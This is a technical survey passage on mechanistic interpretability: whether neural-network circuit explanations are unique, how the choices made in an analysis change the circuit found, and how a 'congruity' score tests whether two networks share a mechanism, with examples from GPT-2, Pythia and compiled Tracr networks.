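No one can list every explanation of a language model, but researchers can test every subset of a small group of neurons. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reported that removing 18 neurons from a model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons such a change requires and whether different neurons could produce it.

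Yavuz tested three models, each with between one and two billion weights, on questions that take two steps to answer. To name the killer of the main character's father in The Lion King, for example, a model first has to identify the main character as Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 influential neurons and copied their activity from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") into a run on the full question. This made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while copying the activity of 12 random neurons never did.

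Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to change the answer in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This depended strongly on the model's confidence, measured as the logit of the right answer minus that of the intermediate answer.

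| Logit difference before the intervention | Successful cases | Cases with two separate subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | 15 | 13 |
| 4 or more | 13 | 4 |

Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, and the two groups contain different questions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Some effect is expected, because a smaller lead takes fewer neurons to overturn. A simple sum of the neurons' effects explained 84 to 90 per cent of the variation between subsets. The separate subsets may therefore be parts of one mechanism spread over many neurons, any few of which can change a close decision.

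A wide margin in favour of the right answer makes it harder for several groups of neurons to overturn that answer, but easier for several circuits to reproduce it. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a large network can contain several faithful circuits for one task that share few connections. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with network size that some very different ones give nearly the same output. When the margin is wide, these small differences do not change the prediction.

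Yavuz also found that a group of neurons can pass the usual checks without carrying information specific to the question. In a smaller model answering questions about capital cities, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for rephrased and new questions. But replacing the chosen neurons' activity with that from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The model seems to depend on a signal from these neurons that is nearly the same whichever city the question is about.

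### Seven analytic choices

Researchers who study the same model and task still have to make choices that can affect the circuit they find. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) studied GPT-2 small and varied seven choices at once, using only options from published software. The task was again to identify who receives something.

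Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their connections. Mahale also converted each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, giving the layers mainly responsible (early, middle or late) and the size of the circuit. Two randomly chosen circuits led to different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. Fixing any one choice only partly reduced this disagreement.

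| Choice held fixed | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Measure of the circuit's success | 59.4% |
| Way of ablating connections | 70.1% |
| Method of scoring connections | 70.2% |
| Threshold for the circuit's size | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted input | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |

Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, the disagreement rate fell to 27.1 per cent. The rate for random circuits compared in the same way was 38.2 per cent, so the discovered circuits contain some information about the model.

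Another limitation is that about a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and circuits of that size were right only about half the time. They are poor explanations of a model that can do the task, so their disagreement does not show that equally good explanations conflict. The study also covers only one model and one task. It is stronger evidence that current methods are sensitive to their settings than that the model has thousands of equally valid explanations.

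### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues consider the view that several explanations are acceptable as long as each lets us predict and control the network's behaviour. They point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

This is a good answer for the XOR formulas that differ only in their names, because no experiment on the network could distinguish them. It is less convincing when explanations would lead to different actions. In Mahale's results, 47.9 per cent of the circuits located the behaviour mainly in early layers and 43.6 per cent in late ones, so an engineer who wanted to edit that behaviour would target different layers depending on the circuit. Explanations that agree on familiar inputs can also make different predictions on new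 ones, as counting and nesting did for the bracket networks. Control alone is also a weak standard, because Yavuz gained some control over the answers through the neurons for capital cities but learned nothing from them about how the model produced those answers.

### Equivalence at a higher level

Different circuits may also be versions of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that varying the inputs for a fixed task produced structurally different but functionally interchangeable circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which an algorithm stayed much the same during training while the components that carried it out changed. They suggest treating the level of description as a hypothesis and revising it if a more abstract level proves more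 stable.

Mahale tested whether the GPT-2 circuits were interchangeable by checking whether they got the same prompts right. They agreed on 60 per cent of prompts, barely more than their accuracies would produce by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits do not share one mechanism.

That conclusion is too strong for the more accurate circuits. Two circuits that are each right 95 per cent of the time and make unrelated mistakes would agree on 90.5 per cent of prompts but have a kappa of zero, because kappa depends almost entirely on the few prompts they get wrong. Low kappa therefore shows that the circuits make different mistakes, but they may still reach correct answers in the same way. Swapping intermediate values between circuits would be a more direct test of whether they do.

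A more abstract description can also hide real differences between circuits. As with the Clock and the Pizza, calling two circuits equivalent is informative only if their shared description still yields predictions that could be wrong.

### Stricter criteria

Better tests can rule out some competing explanations, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows with a small example. A network copies its input X to two neurons, A and B, and outputs "A or B". The output is correct if a researcher keeps only A, only B or both, so all three circuits pass the usual ablation test.

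Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B. Exchanging the two neurons does not change the network, so no other form of simplicity can break the tie. Forcing one neuron to 1 when X is 0 does separate the candidates:

| | Output with A forced to 1 | Output with B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 1 | 1 |

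Only the circuit with both neurons matches the network, and a rule that favoured small circuits would have excluded it. Finding the smallest circuit is often impractical in larger networks, so *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* does not require one.

Adding interventions can never increase the number of explanations that fit perfectly, but it may not reduce that number to one. The interventions in the table are interchange interventions, because forcing A to 1 gives it the value it has when X is 1. Many explanations of the XOR networks passed every test of this kind. In a large network, researchers also do not know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends reporting all the explanations that fit the evidence, instead of choosing one arbitrarily.

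Another approach is to look for the ablations most likely to refute an explanation. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a language model's 67 million weights into simple pieces, only a few of which should matter for any given input. They trained this decomposition so that removing the other pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, would preserve the output, even when the combination was chosen to do the most damage. This works against explanations in which supposedly unnecessary parts still affect the output. It would not settle the example with A and B, because the network gives the right output with either neuron alone, however much the other is weakened.

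## Detecting permutations: testing whether two networks share a mechanism

If one network can have several valid explanations, as Méloux and colleagues found, then two networks with different explanations may still work the same way. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva ask whether researchers can tell that two networks use the same algorithm without identifying the algorithm. If so, researchers could analyse a small network and apply the result to a large one that uses the same algorithm.

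Sun and Toneva treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, XOR formulas that differ only in swapping the labels 0 and 1 are the same interpretation. Nobody can list every network that implements an algorithm, so in practice they compare samples. To check that the comparison works, they needed many different networks whose mechanism they already knew.

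### Writing a program into a transformer

RASP, a programming language that Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021, has operations that correspond to the parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation changes each item of a sequence separately, as an MLP layer does. A select-aggregate operation moves information between positions, as attention does, by selecting which positions each position reads from and averaging the values there. In the sequence 10, 20, 30, for example, a position that selects the first two items receives 15.

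*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. The compiler represents the program's operations as a graph, works out which values each variable can take, and builds an attention or MLP block for each operation. It then arranges the blocks in layers, gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream, and fills in the weight matrices.

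One of their programs sorts lists of numbers without repeats. Given 30, 10, 20, the compiled network first counts how many numbers are smaller than each one, which gives 2, 0 and 1. These counts are the numbers' positions in the sorted list, starting from 0, and a second attention layer moves them there. Repeated numbers would end up in the same position, so another version of the program breaks ties by adding to each number a small multiple of its original position.

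Compiled networks are idealised circuits written as weights, and they look very unlike trained networks. Most of their weights are zero, and no two variables share a direction. One compiled network, which computes the fraction of x's so far in a text, has only 14 values in its residual stream. Twelve describe the input, and the other two each hold one of the program's variables.

### Training variants that keep the mechanism

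Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained more natural networks to run the same programs. They start from a larger network with random weights and match each attention head and MLP layer of the compiled network to one in the same layer of the new network. Some of the new network's heads remain unmatched. Training then penalises the new network if:

1. it gives a wrong answer on an ordinary input;
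2. its output differs from the compiled network's after the researchers copy the activity of a matched part from another run, in both networks;
3. its answer changes after they copy activity from another run into an unmatched part.

The second penalty trains the network to pass interchange interventions, which are usually used to test an explanation. Gupta and colleagues added the third penalty because the unmatched parts could otherwise perform some of the computation. In networks trained without it, many unmatched parts affected the output, even though the matched parts passed every test.

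The resulting weights are distributed much like those of an ordinary trained network. Replacing the activity of the unmatched parts with its average had no effect, but setting it to zero changed some outputs. The third penalty applies only to activity that varies between inputs, so an unmatched part can still supply a constant that the network needs. Gupta and colleagues concede that the intended circuits may not be entirely correct, though they note that many researchers consider ablation with zeros unreliable.

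An imposed mechanism may also fail on unfamiliar inputs. In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) trained GPT-2 large to represent the variables of compiled programs in its residual stream. With a program for counting x's, the model was right on 99.2 per cent of ordinary test strings but only 21.9 per cent of strings containing only x's. But with a program for a simplified bracket task, accuracy was 98.5 per cent on strings three times the usual length. Their training did not include swaps of individual variables, so Gupta and colleagues' networks may be more robust.

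### The congruity score

Sun and Toneva call their measure congruity. To compare two networks, h₁ and h₂, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It takes two variants of h₁ and two of h₂, all of which should keep the mechanism of the original.
2. It runs the variants on the same inputs and records their internal activity.
3. It checks whether a variant of h₁ is at least as similar to the other variant of h₁ as to a variant of h₂.
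4. It makes the same check starting from a variant of h₂.
5. It repeats these steps many times and records how often each check succeeds, as the proportions p₁ and p₂.

The score is

congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|

Even networks with the same mechanism have somewhat different activity, so the difference between h₁ and h₂ means little unless we compare it with the differences among variants of a single network.

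To measure the difference, the algorithm looks for the linear map that best converts one network's activity into the other's, and then for the best map in the opposite direction. The distance is the larger of the two errors:

d(H₁, H₂) = max(min ‖AH₁ − H₂‖, min ‖H₁ − BH₂‖)

H₁ and H₂ contain the activity of all the layers, and A and B are linear maps that may rotate or shrink vectors but not lengthen them. Two networks that store the same values in different directions can therefore match exactly.

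| Result of the checks | p₁ | p₂ | Congruity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variants of both networks are indistinguishable | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Variants of the same network are usually closer | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Variants of the same network are always closer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always closer for h₁, never for h₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows a weakness in the formula. Suppose the variants of h₁ are almost identical, while those of h₂ are all at a distance of 1 from the h₁ variants and 1.4 from one another. The two groups are easy to tell apart, but congruity is 1. Sun and Toneva report only the combined score, not the two proportions, so a high score could in principle have arisen this way.

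### Sorting and counting

The test task is to decide whether a sequence of ten numbers, each from 1 to 10, contains every number exactly once. Order does not matter, so a correct network must give the same answer for every rearrangement of a sequence. Sun and Toneva wrote six programs for the task.

| Program | Steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | Sort; find the difference between neighbours; check that all differences are equal |
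| 2 | Sort from largest to smallest; add each number's position; check that all results are equal |
| 3 | Sort; interleave the list with its reverse; add neighbours; check that all sums are equal |
| 4 | Sort; check that odd and even numbers alternate |
| 5 | Check for repeats; add neighbours; check that all results are equal |
| 6 | Replace each number with the count of smaller numbers; check for repeats |

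The sequence 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 8, 10 contains 1 twice and lacks 7. Program 4 sorts it into 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 and finds two odd numbers in a row. Checking that odd and even numbers alternate catches every error, because alternation requires each of the nine steps in the sorted list to be at least 1, and nine such steps fit between 1 and 10 only if each is exactly 1. Program 6 replaces both 1s with 0, since no number in the sequence is smaller, and finds the repeat. Looking for repeats is enough because ten different whole numbers from 1 to 10 must include every number in that range.

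As the paper summarises them, some of the programs are inexact. Program 1, for example, would accept ten copies of the number 7 because all the differences are zero.

Sun and Toneva used the method of Gupta and colleagues to train 100 variants of each program, with two to six layers and embeddings of 32 to 2,048 values. All 600 networks were at least 96 per cent accurate. The significance of that accuracy depends on the test sequences, because only about one in 2,756 possible sequences is a permutation. A network that always answered "no" would be right on 99.96 per cent of random sequences.

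Variants of the same program had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between the sorting and counting programs. If variants of the same program were closer at least half the time, they were closer in about 79 per cent of comparisons in the first case and 99.5 per cent in the second. The 0.43 average covers a four-by-four block of scores, which may include each program's comparison with itself. If it does, and those scores are close to 1, the average between different sorting programs was only about 0.24.

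The scores therefore separated all six programs and were higher for programs that share a sorting step. However, sharing a step does not always raise congruity much. Tracr's sorting program begins by counting smaller numbers, as program 6 does. If the sorting programs here use the same routine, they share that step with program 6, yet their congruity scores with it were close to zero.

This was also a favourable test, because training had forced every network to store its program's variables in particular parts. Networks that learn the task only from examples are not forced to do this, so their mechanisms may be less cleanly separated.

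### Finding the right name in GPT-2 and Pythia

Sun and Toneva then turned to indirect-object identification in language models. After "When Ann and Tom arrived, Ann handed the keys to", a model should predict "Tom". *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) had traced how Pythia models do this. Some attention heads detect that "Ann" appears twice, and others pass on a signal to avoid that name. Finally, name-mover heads copy "Tom" to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the logit of "Ann".

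Tigges and colleagues followed these heads through training on 300 billion tokens. In the model with 160 million weights, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. As heads lost their roles, others took over, and performance remained stable.

To test whether the algorithm had also remained the same, the researchers measured how much of the effect at each step came from heads of the expected types. These shares changed little during training and were similar in models with up to 2.8 billion weights. They were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the last step. This is good evidence that the described algorithm persists, but other heads supplied the rest of the effect, so other mechanisms may also contribute. Tigges and colleagues also warn that they studied simple tasks and a single family of models, and that harder tasks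 may allow more variety. Biderman and colleagues cite these findings to support describing mechanisms at a level that does not depend on which neurons take part.

GPT-2 uses similar heads, but its copy-suppression heads harm performance by lowering the logit of the correct name, whereas Pythia's help by lowering the logit of the wrong name.

Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the activity of heads outside its known circuit with activity from a sentence with the names swapped. On 200 sentences, congruity averaged 0.13 between the GPT-2 and Pythia families, but 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found one shared circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models.

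The difference in mechanism may not have caused the low score, because the two families also differ in architecture and training data. Comparing them on a task that both solve in the same way would help separate these causes. Pythia-160M was also unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M to GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva do not know why.

Scores from different experiments are hard to compare. In another test, Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word in ordinary text with how it labels parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 across all words, higher than the average among programs that all begin by sorting. The scores for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation were higher than 0.48, but those for articles and prepositions were not. This fits the idea that predicting a closing bracket depends mostly on grammar, but a score of 0.48 on its own would not show that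 two mechanisms are related.

### Choosing the variants

To make variants of a language model, researchers must find parts that can each be removed without affecting the model's performance on the task. But two heads that back each other up would both pass this check, and a variant that alters both may no longer use the original mechanism.

The choice of variants also sets the level of description. If they differ only in unused heads, they share all the details of the original network, and another network with the same general algorithm may look different. If they differ more widely, more networks will seem equivalent. One of Sun and Toneva's theorems includes this dependence:

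distance between interpretations ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + distance between activity + error terms

Here κ₁ and κ₂ are the largest distances between any two networks that implement the same interpretation. A vague interpretation fits very different networks, so its κ is large and similar activity guarantees little about whether the interpretations match.

The linear measure can also miss a shared mechanism. If one network stores a number as a position along a line and another stores it as an angle on a circle, no linear map converts the first form into the second. Sun and Toneva say their framework allows more flexible measures, but Sutter and colleagues showed that a complex enough map can make even a random network appear to run an algorithm.

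Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that compares weights directly, ignoring differences that leave the computation unchanged, in *A rigorous metric for deciding when two neural networks are equivalent*. The measure does not depend on a sample of inputs, so it could detect differences that appear only on unfamiliar inputs, but it applies only to a class of tensor-based models.

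### Applying the test to the Clock and the Pizza

Sun and Toneva did not test modular addition, so any prediction about the Clock and the Pizza is an inference from how congruity works. The networks' frequencies would probably affect congruity more than which of the two algorithms they use. Suppose two Clock networks add modulo 59, one with frequency 3 and the other with frequency 17. The numbers 0 and 20 are 6° apart on the first circle but about 85° apart on the second. No linear map can move every number from its place on one circle to its place on the other, because waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the full set of numbers.

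Networks trained from different seeds usually learn different frequencies, so congruity would be close to zero even for two Clocks if the variants differed only in unused parts. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the shapes of the representations, since a circle has the same shape at any frequency.

Comparing networks with the same frequencies would be fairer. A linear map can turn the torus of a network with independent phases into the disc of an exact Pizza, but no linear map can do the reverse. Since the distance uses the larger of the two errors, congruity should distinguish them. Model A and Model B would probably look much more alike, because both have discs in their first layer. But Model B might rely on a small signal outside the disc, which would barely affect the linear fit, so a high score would not settle whether the two networks run the same algorithm.

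Allowing the variants of each algorithm to use any frequencies would create the opposite problem. Differences in frequency could then outweigh the difference between the Clock and the Pizza, so congruity might be high even if the algorithms were distinct. The result would depend on how much variation the researchers allowed within one algorithm, which is what the two sides already disagree about.
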